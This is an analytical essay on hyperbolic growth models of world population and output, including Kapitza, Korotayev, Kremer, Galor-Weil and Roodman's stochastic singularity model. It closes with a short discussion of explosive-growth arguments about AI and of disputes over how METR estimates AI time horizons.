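The UN has lowered its projected population peak and moved it earlier with each recent revision. In 2019 it expected 10.9 billion people in 2100, with the total still rising. In 2022 it expected a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086, and in 2024 a peak of just under 10.3 billion in 2084. It now puts the chance of a peak before 2100 at 80%, compared with about 30% a decade earlier. These revisions show that demographers have also been slow to recognize how fast fertility was falling. Fernández-Villaverde projects a much earlier peak of 9 billion in 2056, mainly because he assumes a faster decline in fertility.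 红星新闻 reports that in his model, world fertility is about 2.2 or lower in 2026, which may already be below the world's replacement level.

### The rate crossed twenty years before the total

The 1960 equation implies a growth rate of 0.99/τ, where τ is the number of years left until 2026.87. The actual rates in the table are rounded UN estimates.

| Year | Growth rate implied by the equation | Actual growth rate |
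|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1975 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 14% | 1.0% |
| 2025 | 53% | 0.8% |

The actual growth rate fell below the curve's around 1975, about twenty years before the population did. A population total accumulates all earlier growth, so a short calculation gives the length of the delay. Suppose that when the rates cross, the real population is ahead of the curve by L, measured as a difference in logarithms. Suppose also that the gap between the two rates then widens by g every year. After t years the real population has lost gt²/2 of its lead, so the totals cross after

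t = √(2L/g)

In 1975 the world had about 4.07 billion people and the equation gave 3.59 billion, so L was 0.125. Between 1975 and 1990 the gap between the rates widened by about 0.06 percentage points a year, so g was about 0.0006. The formula gives 20 years, which puts the crossing around 1995.

If a curve had matched the population exactly in 1975, then with the same g the total would have been 3% away from it after ten years and 7% after fifteen. The typical error of the original fit was 7%, so until about 1990 an analyst who looked only at totals could have mistaken the discrepancy for ordinary scatter.

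The reciprocal plot hides the change in the same way. Its slope is the growth rate divided by the population, which halved from about 0.7% per billion people in 1964 to 0.33% in 1990, and was 0.1% in 2026. But on a graph that starts in 1700, when 1/N was more than five times as high as in 1964, the points since 1964 all fall in the bottom fifth. Yakovenko, who worked from such a graph, dates the slowdown from 2000.

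Growth rates are noisy. The annual rate dipped in 1959 and 1960, and an analyst watching it might have announced the end of hyperbolic growth four years before the rate peaked. A five- or ten-year average would have avoided that mistake and still shown the reversal by about 1980.

### Falling deaths could happen only once

The transition raises a more serious objection to the hyperbola for the period when it fitted best. From 1800 to 1960 the growth rate rose from about 0.5% to about 2%, and demographers attribute most of that rise to the first half of the transition.

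A rough calculation supports them. In a population of constant size, the birth rate and the death rate both equal 1 divided by life expectancy. Our World in Data's *Population Growth* puts global life expectancy before 1800 at less than 28 years, which implies at least 36 births and 36 deaths per 1,000 people. In 1950 the birth rate was almost the same, at 36.9, while the death rate had fallen to 19.4. By these figures, almost all of the rise in the growth rate came from people living longer. The life expectancies are reconstructions, and the world average includes regions such as western Europe where birth rates had fallen a long way by 1950, but these errors would have to be very large to reverse the result.

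Falling death rates can raise population growth only so far, because the death rate cannot go below zero. With 36.9 births per 1,000, a population in which nobody died would grow by 3.7% a year, and the growth rate in the 1960 equation passes that level in 2000. If deaths instead fell to their 2025 level of 7.7 per 1,000, a more realistic limit, growth would be 2.9%, which the equation passes in 1993. So the equation would have failed by the 1990s even if women had kept having five children each. To match it after that, the birth rate would have had to rise without limit.

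Defenders of hyperbolic growth can reasonably answer part of this objection by arguing that larger populations produce more inventions. Population size may then have raised the growth rate through vaccines, sewers and better harvests, which would make the fall in deaths the mechanism behind the hyperbola. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*, an essay by the anthropologist Andrey Korotayev, describes a feedback loop of this kind between population and technology. The growth rate also rose between 1500 and 1800, before modern medicine, although the figures for those centuries are weak.

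A mechanism that works by reducing deaths can speed up population growth only until few early deaths are left to prevent. Much of the acceleration after 1945 came from the spread of vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides to Asia, Africa and Latin America. Richer countries with a minority of the world's people had developed most of these, and poorer countries adopted them within a few decades. This change was very large but could not be repeated, and it happened in the decades that carry the most weight in a fit to population totals. Both points limit what a hyperbolic fit can establish.

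### Kapitza's generation

Kapitza kept the hyperbola and gave it a limit. On a hyperbola the number of people added per year is C/(t_c − t)², which becomes infinite at t_c. Kapitza added the square of a constant G to the denominator:

dN/dt = C/[(t_c − t)² + G²]

G is the length of a generation, which he put at about 45 years. Long before t_c, the extra term makes almost no difference. The annual increase peaks at C/G² at t_c and then falls symmetrically. The population is half its final size at t_c and levels off at πC/G. With C at 200 billion person-years, the peak increase is 99 million people a year and the final population is 14 billion.

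The predicted peak increase is close to the actual 93 million, but his values for t_c, first 2007 and later 2000, are both well after the actual peak around 1990. The formula also implies that the growth rate peaks at 0.72/G, or 1.6%, about 19 years before t_c. With the revised t_c, that would be 1981, but the actual growth rate peaked in 1964 at 2.25%.

Kapitza published the model in 1992, when the growth rate had been falling for almost thirty years, so he added the slowdown after it had begun. The next table shows what the formula would have forecast in 1960. The formula is fitted to the averages Taagepera compiled for 1900 and 1960, first with a G of 45 years and then with 25.

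| | 1800 (billions) | 1950 | 1980 | 2000 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0.94 | 2.53 | 4.44 | 6.02 | 8.3 |
| G = 45 (t_c = 2013) | 0.90 | 2.68 | 4.05 | 5.56 | 8.0 |
| G = 25 (t_c = 2025) | 0.92 | 2.67 | 4.19 | 6.47 | 13.3 |

With G at 45, a forecast made in 1960 would have come within 4% of the 2026 population, far closer than one from the original equation. That is the best evidence for Kapitza's approach. But the versions with G at 45 and G at 25 agree almost exactly before 1960, so a forecaster could not have used the population figures of the time to choose between them. The average age of mothers when they give birth is below 30, which makes 25 at least as natural a length for a generation. Golosovsky writes that the model "can't be easily justified" and that the reasons for the maximum in growth remain obscure.

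Kapitza's formula also predicts a final population, though this cannot be tested yet. If the population is half its final size when the annual increase peaks, then the 5.33 billion people of 1990 imply a final total of 10.7 billion. That is near the UN's projected peak, but Kapitza's curve levels off at its ceiling, while the UN expects a slow decline afterwards.

### Literacy and the end of growth

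Korotayev and two colleagues, Artemy Malkov and Daria Khaltourina, wanted a cause for the slowdown that they could measure. They chose literacy, because women with more schooling have fewer children. Golosovsky sets out their equations. Here S is the output per person above subsistence, l is the literate share of the population, and r, γ and a are constants:

dN/dt = rNS(1 − l)

dS/dt = γNS

dl/dt = aSl(1 − l)

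While few people can read, 1 − l is close to 1. Dividing the second equation by the first then shows that S rises in proportion to N, so the first equation gives hyperbolic growth. As surplus output grows, literacy spreads along an S-shaped curve. This brings 1 − l, and with it population growth, down towards zero, while output per person keeps rising exponentially.

The equations have a further consequence. Dividing the first by the third removes both S and time and leaves dN/dl = rN/(al), whose solution is

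N = N_max·l^(r/a)

Here N_max is the population ceiling, reached when everybody can read. Population is therefore proportional to a power of the literacy rate, and the present values of both give the ceiling. If r/a is about 1 and nearly nine in ten adults can read, the ceiling is a little over 9 billion. This forecast is easier to test than Kapitza's, because the relation between N and l can be checked against literacy surveys at every date.

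The model appeared in 2006, four decades after growth peaked, so its slowdown was also added afterwards. But literacy data come from outside the population series, and the link between literacy and fertility was known independently, so this addition has more support than a constant chosen to fit the population data. One weakness is that population in the model can stop growing but can't fall, because 1 − l is never negative. According to UN DESA, by 2024 the population had peaked in 63 countries and areas with 28% of the world's people. Golosovsky adds that the model cannot explain why the growth rate of surplus output also started to fall in the 1960s.

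Golosovsky suggests that the 1960s brought a phase transition, an abrupt change of state like the freezing of water, rather than a gradual shift in the balance between two forces. Population growth, output growth and several other series all turned when the population reached about 3 billion, more sharply than smooth equations predict. Golosovsky measures the new state by the share of Europeans living in the European Union or its predecessors, which rose from the same period. This is a very loose indicator, and Golosovsky leaves open what the two phases are and which variable drives the change.

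### Income, schooling and the number of children

Kremer's fuller model has population growth rise with income among the poor and fall with income among the rich. Part of the slowdown follows from the theory itself. The simple version has the population grow fast enough to keep everyone at subsistence, which real populations can't do indefinitely, because there is a limit to how many children women can bear. If the population actually grows at rate n, income per person grows at

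(1 − α)(N/C − n)

The bracketed term is the gap between the population growth rate that the hyperbola requires and the actual rate. When population grows too slowly to keep up with technology, income per person must rise. With Kremer's C of 191 billion and α at two-thirds, this gap alone should have raised income per person by about 0.3% a year in 1990 and 0.6% in 2000.

Someone could have made that argument in 1960. It shows that hyperbolic growth has to stop, but not that the growth rate then falls. Golosovsky added a ceiling on growth, but no rule about fertility, to a simpler pair of Korotayev's equations, and the growth rate levelled off at a constant. His equations fit the data only until about 1960. Kremer gets the fall by assuming that richer people have fewer children. He made that assumption in 1993, when he could already see the growth rate falling. It was reasonable, because rich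 countries did have lower fertility.

The assumption has since become less secure. 红星新闻 reports that Fernández-Villaverde and his co-author found fertility still falling in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign that it has stabilised for good in any of them. The decline now reaches low-income countries and people with little schooling, the groups that demographers expected to keep the world's birth rate up. The two economists think very rich countries could eventually have the highest fertility, and that it could still be below replacement. If they are right, neither income nor literacy alone determines how many children people have, and single-variable models will underestimate how far growth can fall.

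In 2000 the economists Oded Galor and David Weil tried to derive the fall from parents' decisions, in the first version of what Galor later called unified growth theory. In their model a child takes up a share b of a parent's time, plus a further share e if the parents educate the child. Parents who are comfortably above subsistence give a fixed share θ of their time to children, so the number of children is

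n = θ/(b + e)

If schooling doubles the time each child takes, parents have half as many. Poor parents must first work long enough to feed themselves, so higher income frees time for them to raise more children. A larger population speeds up technical progress, as in Kremer's model. Faster progress makes education more valuable, so schooling rises and fertility falls. The same equations therefore produce slow growth, then acceleration, then a slowdown, without a specified date at which the rules change.

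Galor and Weil built the model to reproduce a sequence of events that historians already knew. The model gives no date for the peak and no maximum growth rate, so it is equally consistent with a growth peak in 1900 or 2050. It does make claims about the intermediate steps, but the evidence for these is mixed. In England fertility began its long decline in the 1870s, as schooling became compulsory, but in France it began to fall in the late eighteenth century, before mass schooling and before much industry.

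### What lowers birth rates

Demographers agree more on what lowered fertility than on how much each influence mattered. Fewer children die, so parents need fewer births to reach the family size they want. Women stay at school longer, marry later and have more access to paid work. Contraception makes it easier to stop having children. Children in cities cost more and contribute less labour than children on farms. UN CEB's *Common Messages on Demographic Change* (2026), a statement by the board that coordinates UN agencies, lists empowerment among the influences that contributed to the transition and in some cases benefited from it. Lower fertility also affects education and employment, since women with fewer children find it easier to study and work.

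Evidence from the Matlab area of Bangladesh comes close to an experiment. In 1977, health workers began to bring a choice of contraceptives to women's homes in about half the villages. The economists Shareen Joshi and Paul Schultz later found fertility about 15% lower in those villages than in the others. Access to contraception therefore matters, but fertility also fell a long way in the comparison villages, so most of the decline had other causes.

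Ansley Coale, who had written to *Science* about the doomsday paper in 1961, later led a Princeton study of the fertility decline in hundreds of European provinces. It found that the decline had begun at very different levels of income, schooling and child mortality. Fertility often fell at about the same time in neighbouring provinces that shared a language or religion, which suggests that ideas about family size spread from person to person. This makes the timing of the decline hard to predict from economic data alone, and even harder to predict from population size.

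Population totals published before 1960 could not have revealed these causes, because they reflect only the difference between births and deaths, which can be the same in very different societies. World population grew by an average of 0.87% a year between 1900 and 1950, and by 0.84% in 2026. Women had about five children each in the earlier period, and many of those children died. In 2026 women have just over two, and nearly all survive. The 1960 paper began with separate terms for fertility and mortality, but then fitted a curve to their combined effect.

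The relevant information was in the birth registers of the countries that had gone through the transition first. But those countries held a minority of the world's people, and falling deaths in the rest of the world more than offset the decline in their births. The post-war baby boom also made it reasonable in 1960 to doubt whether low fertility would last. World fertility peaked three years after the paper appeared.

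Demographers had nevertheless described the demographic transition by then. Warren Thompson sorted countries by their stage in the transition in 1929, Adolphe Landry wrote of a demographic revolution in 1934, and Frank Notestein argued in 1945 that the rest of the world would follow Europe. Our World in Data calls the slowdown "not only predictable but also predicted." Demographers predicted the direction of change better than its size. Notestein underestimated how fast death rates would fall in poor countries and expected about 3.3 billion people in 2000, a figure the world passed around 1965.

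## Fitting the curve to world output instead of population

Falling birth rates ended the acceleration of population, but the world economy kept growing. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while population rose by only a quarter. Some defenders of accelerating growth models therefore switched from population to output. Richer parents have fewer children, but richer societies spend more on schooling, machines and research, so the supply of new ideas may keep rising with output even when births do not. Roodman chose gross world product (GWP) over population because he considers output a better indicator of the capacity to innovate.

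A hyperbola can fit world output where it fails for population only if output kept accelerating after population stopped accelerating. The output figures for early centuries are also no better than the population figures.

### How economists estimate past output

Gross world product (GWP) is population multiplied by average income per person. Modern figures come from national accounts, which hardly any country had before the twentieth century. For earlier dates, Roodman multiplied population estimates, mostly McEvedy and Jones's before 1500, by Maddison's estimates of income per person.

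| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person (1990 dollars) | GWP (billions of 1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 400 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 168 | 467 | 78 |
| 1000 | 265 | 453 | 120 |
| 1500 | 438 | 625 | 274 |
| 1820 | 1,042 | 712 | 741 |
| 1913 | 1,793 | 1,543 | 2,767 |
| 2019 | 7,620 | 9,663 | 73,640 |

The income of $400 per person for 10,000 BCE is Maddison's assumption about the cost of bare subsistence. Between then and 1820, population rose 261-fold and income per person less than twofold. On a logarithmic scale, population accounts for about nine-tenths of the growth in output over that period. Any error in the population series carries over almost unchanged into GWP.

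For dates between Maddison's, Roodman also assumes that income rose and fell with population. As a result, his estimate of average income drops from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, across the Black Death, although historians think that incomes in Europe rose after it.

DeLong's older series depends on population even more. He found that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. He then used that relationship to estimate incomes back to one million BCE from Kremer's population growth rates. His method gives a rise in income of over a fifth between the years 1 and 1000, whereas Maddison later estimated a slight fall. DeLong also published a version with an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000, to allow for better and more varied goods. Roodman left out this adjustment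 because goods had improved before 1800 too.

The population estimate for the year 1 matters as much here as in the population series. Roodman's GWP grows by 0.039% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 and by 0.083% from then to 1500. If the UN's estimate of 300 million people in the year 1 is used and everything else stays the same, both rates are 0.045% and the acceleration disappears. Using the UN's higher population figure for 1500 as well raises the second rate only to 0.054%.

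### A hyperbola with random shocks

Roodman wrote his paper in 2020 and posted it on a preprint server in May 2026. He wanted to correct the fault he saw in Kremer's regression, where shocks do not carry over from one period to the next. In Roodman's model, chance is part of growth itself:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Y is GWP, and the first term is the scale-exponent equation. The constant δ adds a fixed rate of growth, or of decay if it is negative. The last term adds a random shock at every instant, and σ sets the typical size of the shocks. A negative shock leaves less output to invest, so it slows growth long afterwards, and a positive one can bring a takeoff forward by centuries.

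The model is easier to work with using X = Y^(−B), which falls to zero along a straight line when there are no shocks or decay, as on the reciprocal plot. Shocks make the path irregular. The mathematician William Feller studied this kind of path in 1951, and economists later used it in finance, so a formula already existed for the probability of each value of X at any later date. Roodman used it to calculate how probable each GWP figure was, given the one before it, and chose the constants that made the whole series most probable.

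Roodman tested his method on artificial histories generated with a known B. Its estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05 around the true value, compared with 0.136 for a regression like Kremer's.

For the real series from 10,000 BCE to 2019, he estimated B at 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a little under half. Starting from output in 2019, the median date at which simulated output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The probability that simulated output never becomes infinite is about 10^−69.

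That probability follows almost entirely from the equation, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. In the fitted model, output can avoid a singularity only if shocks push it down to the level where decay outweighs growth. That level is about $69 million a year, enough to keep some 170,000 people at subsistence, and about a millionth of world output in 2019. If the decay rate δ were zero, no such level would exist and the singularity would be certain. Roodman estimates δ at 0.003% a year with a standard error four times as large, so the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The standard error of the probability is nearly fifty times the estimated probability.

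From 10,000 BCE, the paper puts the chance of no singularity at 1.6 in ten billion. Roodman's companion article gives 1 in 100 million, which matches the paper's standard error rather than its estimate.

### How well the model fits

Roodman also ran 10,000 simulated histories forward from 10,000 BCE. Actual GWP stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these, closer to the middle than most of the simulated histories did. This is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because Roodman chose the constants to fit this one history. The 35 observations also amount to far fewer independent tests, since a series near the middle in the year 1000 will usually still be near the middle in 1100.

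A stricter check is to compute each figure's percentile among the model's forecasts from the previous figure. If the model is right, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and each should be unrelated to the one before. They are spread evenly enough, but successive percentiles are clearly correlated. They rise through 1820, 1870 and 1913, then fall steadily from 1960.

The pattern is stronger when each figure is compared with forecasts from a model fitted only to earlier data. Output in 1820 is above the 90th percentile of the forecasts from the model fitted up to 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 are also above the 90th percentile of their forecasts, even though the model was by then fitted to the earlier high figures too. The four most recent figures, from 1990 on, are all low relative to the forecasts. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with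 the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

### How far the date moves

Roodman re-estimated the model on several versions of the data.

| Data | B | Median singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Same, with yearly figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From one million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
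| Same, with yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, early output lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Preferred series, early output raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| DeLong's series, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
| World population instead of GWP | 0.56 | 2175 |

B is well above 0 in every row, so the finding that growth sped up does not depend on these choices. It is also well below the value of about 1 that Kremer found for population. AI Impacts plotted DeLong's output series and judged that growth rates rise roughly in proportion to the size of the economy, which would also mean a B of about 1. Roodman's method gives about half that for DeLong's figures.

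The tests with lower and higher early output use uncertainty ranges from HYDE, the land-use database, which run from 1% for 2000 to 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. In each test, Roodman moved all the early figures in the same direction, shifting older figures more. The result would therefore hold if the whole ancient world had been poorer or richer than Maddison thought. The tests do not show what happens if a single figure is inconsistent with those before and after it, which is the problem with the year 1.

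Adding the nineteen years from 2000 to 2019 moved the fitted singularity date later by sixteen years. The dates from population fits also moved later as new counts came in. The date from DeLong's series, 2022, has already passed.

The choice between yearly and ten-yearly figures after 1950 moves the date by 26 years. Roodman prefers the ten-yearly ones because output tends to return to trend after a boom or slump, which would bias B downwards in yearly data. This concern is reasonable, but the spacing would make no systematic difference if the model were correct. Part of the problem is that the equation makes shocks grow with output. With Roodman's constants, the random part of world growth in 2019 has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points a year, but actual growth stayed between about −1% and 7% every year from 1951 to 2019. Roodman tied the size of the shocks to B to keep the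 equation solvable, and he warns that this may misstate how random economic history was.

When the yearly series begins in one million BCE, the fitted model gives early humans a 98% chance of never taking off, and only one of 99 simulated histories took off within a quarter of a million years. Roodman suggests that humanity may have been lucky, and that only in a lucky history could anyone write a paper about it. His other explanation is that the model leaves out something important, which he says it surely does. He prefers to start in 10,000 BCE, partly because the arrival of language some 40,000 to 50,000 years ago may have been a structural break.

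### What the random shocks leave unsolved

Adding shocks solves a statistical problem with most earlier fits. They did not specify how population or output could depart from the curve, so they gave no way to judge how large a departure would count against them. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman pointed out that with an error term of no stated kind, "every model then fits", including the skyline of Manhattan. With a specified error process, his model gives standard errors, handles periods of very different lengths, and can fail statistical tests.

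The shocks do not test the functional form. Roodman formally compares his model with one in which growth has no tendency to speed up, and decisively rejects that alternative. But he does not compare it with curves that accelerate without a singularity, or with chains of exponentials such as Hanson's. In his equation, growth can speed up persistently only if B is positive, so any acceleration in the data counts as evidence for a singularity.

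The model also applies one set of constants to foragers, peasants and factory workers. Because it has only one variable, it can't represent a society in which population growth absorbs every gain in output for thousands of years and then stops. It does badly when fitted to income per person alone, because incomes hardly moved for a long time and then rose suddenly. The median simulated history takes off before 6600 BCE.

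### Whether B must equal 1 or only exceed 0

Garfinkel's study defined its hypothesis as a growth rate roughly proportional to the size of the economy, which means a B of 1. Roodman objected that the study switched between this and the weaker claim that B is above 0, so readers could mistake a rejection of one for a rejection of the other. Any B above 0 gives a singularity, and his own estimate was 0.55. He suggested that "Was Kremer (1993) wrong?" would be a better title if the point was to reject a B of 1.

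Garfinkel accepted the criticism and agreed that B above 0 was the more important hypothesis. He had concentrated on B = 1 partly because the radiocarbon curves were too crude to distinguish exponential growth from weak acceleration, but might distinguish it from strong acceleration. He and Roodman also had different aims. Garfinkel mainly wanted to test Kremer's explanation of the Industrial Revolution, and only data from before the Industrial Revolution matter for that test because every theory is built to explain the acceleration that followed, whereas a forecaster has no reason to discard the later data.

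Garfinkel then set a standard for Kremer's theory. With accurate population figures from 5000 BCE to 1700 and a realistic error term, the estimate of B should not be significantly below 0.5. Roodman's estimate of 0.55 does not settle whether the theory meets this standard, because it uses data up to 2019.

Roodman is right that B need not be 1. But a test of whether B is above 0 is easy to pass, because growth that rose in one or two steps would also pass, as Kremer's regressions showed. The sign of B is also very little help in dating the singularity, since a small B can put it centuries away.

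Garfinkel also doubted hyperbolic forecasts more generally. When a growth rate has recently risen a lot, a hyperbola will often be the simplest curve that fits acceptably, but he suspected that extending it usually gives a bad forecast, because the rise is more often a one-off change. He did not count cases, though the population hyperbola is one that forecast badly.

Roodman also replied to the case for caution by arguing that his model's outcomes are so extreme that giving it even a little weight in a conventional forecast makes the expected value of future output infinite. The arithmetic is correct, but the same would be true of any model that allows infinite output, however poorly it fitted the data. The argument is a reason to take extreme outcomes seriously, but it does not show that his model predicts them well.

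### Output growth since 1950

The case for fitting output instead of population is that output kept accelerating when population did not, but Roodman's own series does not support this for the past half-century. The table compares actual growth with the rate, excluding shocks, that his preferred constants imply at the start of each period.

| Period | Actual GWP growth per year | Growth rate implied by the model |
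|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| 1950–60 | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| 1960–70 | 4.9% | 2.2% |
| 1970–80 | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| 1980–90 | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| 2000–10 | 3.8% | 4.9% |
| 2010–19 | 3.5% | 6.0% |

World output grew fastest in the 1960s, when population growth also peaked. By 2019 the model implied growth of about 7% a year, more than twice the actual rate, which is why its median date for the singularity is 2047. With the same B and the actual growth rate of about 3%, the date would be around 2080.

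The demographic transition caused part of the slowdown, because output growth is the sum of population growth and growth in income per person. Between the 1960s and the 2010s, output growth fell by 1.4 percentage points, and slower population growth accounts for 0.8 points of that drop. Fitting the curve to output instead of population therefore does not remove the effect of falling birth rates.

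Growth in income per person in the richest economies shows no acceleration to extrapolate. In the United States, income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker that also employed Roodman, estimates that growth at the economic frontier has been about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. In a survey that Davidson cites, economists expected world income per person to grow by an average of 2.1% a year until 2100. They had seen figures only for the twentieth century, so the survey is weak evidence of how they would weigh the longer record.

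Roodman does not think steady growth refutes the accelerating model, because economists find acceleration easier to explain. The standard growth model, which Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s, produces steady growth because it assumes that technology improves at a constant rate. When Roodman let output feed back into technology, capital, education and population, the simulated economies almost always took off or decayed instead. Two of them were identical except that one started with 0.03117 units of everything but people and the other with 0.03107. The first took off around 1800 and the second never did. Charles Jones has proposed that population growth is the ultimate source of steady income growth, but Roodman notes that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income growth hardly changed. He thinks two centuries of steady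 growth could be a temporary departure from a longer acceleration, or a transition to slower growth.

Davidson has an explanation for both patterns. For most of history, more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. Around 1880 the demographic transition broke the link from output to people in the richest countries. Capital and technology could not keep growth accelerating without a growing supply of labour, so growth settled at a constant rate. The number of researchers kept rising, but ideas became harder to find at about the same pace. On this account, growth should slow further as population growth falls.

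Roodman's equations support Davidson on this point. Roodman's estimate of φ, the effect of existing technology on further invention, was −3.0 for the United States, well above the lower limit of −9 for explosive growth in his model. But that limit assumes that extra output produces extra people. If output does not affect population growth, the limit rises to about −1.6, and the American estimate falls below it. His fit to GWP since 10,000 BCE implies a φ of about 0.2, above both limits, but most of that record comes from the time when extra output still produced extra people.

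Neither Roodman nor Davidson expects infinite output. Roodman lists several things his model leaves out, including the time inventions take to spread, people's reactions to rapid change, and the limited flow of energy from the sun. In one simulation he added natural resources that the economy uses up, and the takeoff ended in a collapse. He reads the singularity as a sign that growth is unstable and could spike or plunge. Davidson gives some weight to both steady growth and acceleration. He gives more to steady growth for the near future, because its data are better and more recent, and more to acceleration over longer horizons.

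### Long-run fits in arguments about AI

Roodman and Davidson studied the long record partly to judge whether artificial intelligence could speed up growth. Davidson argues that AI systems able to replace workers in both production and research would restore the link between output and new ideas, since extra output could buy more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. He considers growth above 30% a year by 2100 plausible but far from certain. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such models are too sensitive to the returns to accumulated inputs. If returns are slightly below a critical value, growth levels off, and if they are slightly above it, output becomes infinite. This sensitivity is a good reason to distrust precise forecasts, though steady growth in these models also requires returns to equal the critical value exactly. Roodman's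 fit adds little to either side, because the argument depends on how fully machines can replace people, and a series that begins in 10,000 BCE provides almost no evidence about that. The forum post *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* works out what his model implies for the arrival of transformative AI but advises against using it as a forecast. It finds the model useful only for answering the claim that such a change would be unprecedented or inconsistent with history.

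Similar disputes have arisen over measures of AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a system's "time horizon", the length of software task that it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a human professional. METR fitted exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves to these horizons by release date, and the exponential fitted substantially better. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) disputes that conclusion, noting that METR first estimates each horizon with a statistical model and then fits the trend as if the estimates were exact. Treating interpolated population figures as data raises the same problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-estimates the horizons from METR's public data on 228 tasks. One of its alternative models was better overall than METR's method at predicting which tasks the systems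 would complete, so the paper suggests that this model's horizons may summarise the data better.
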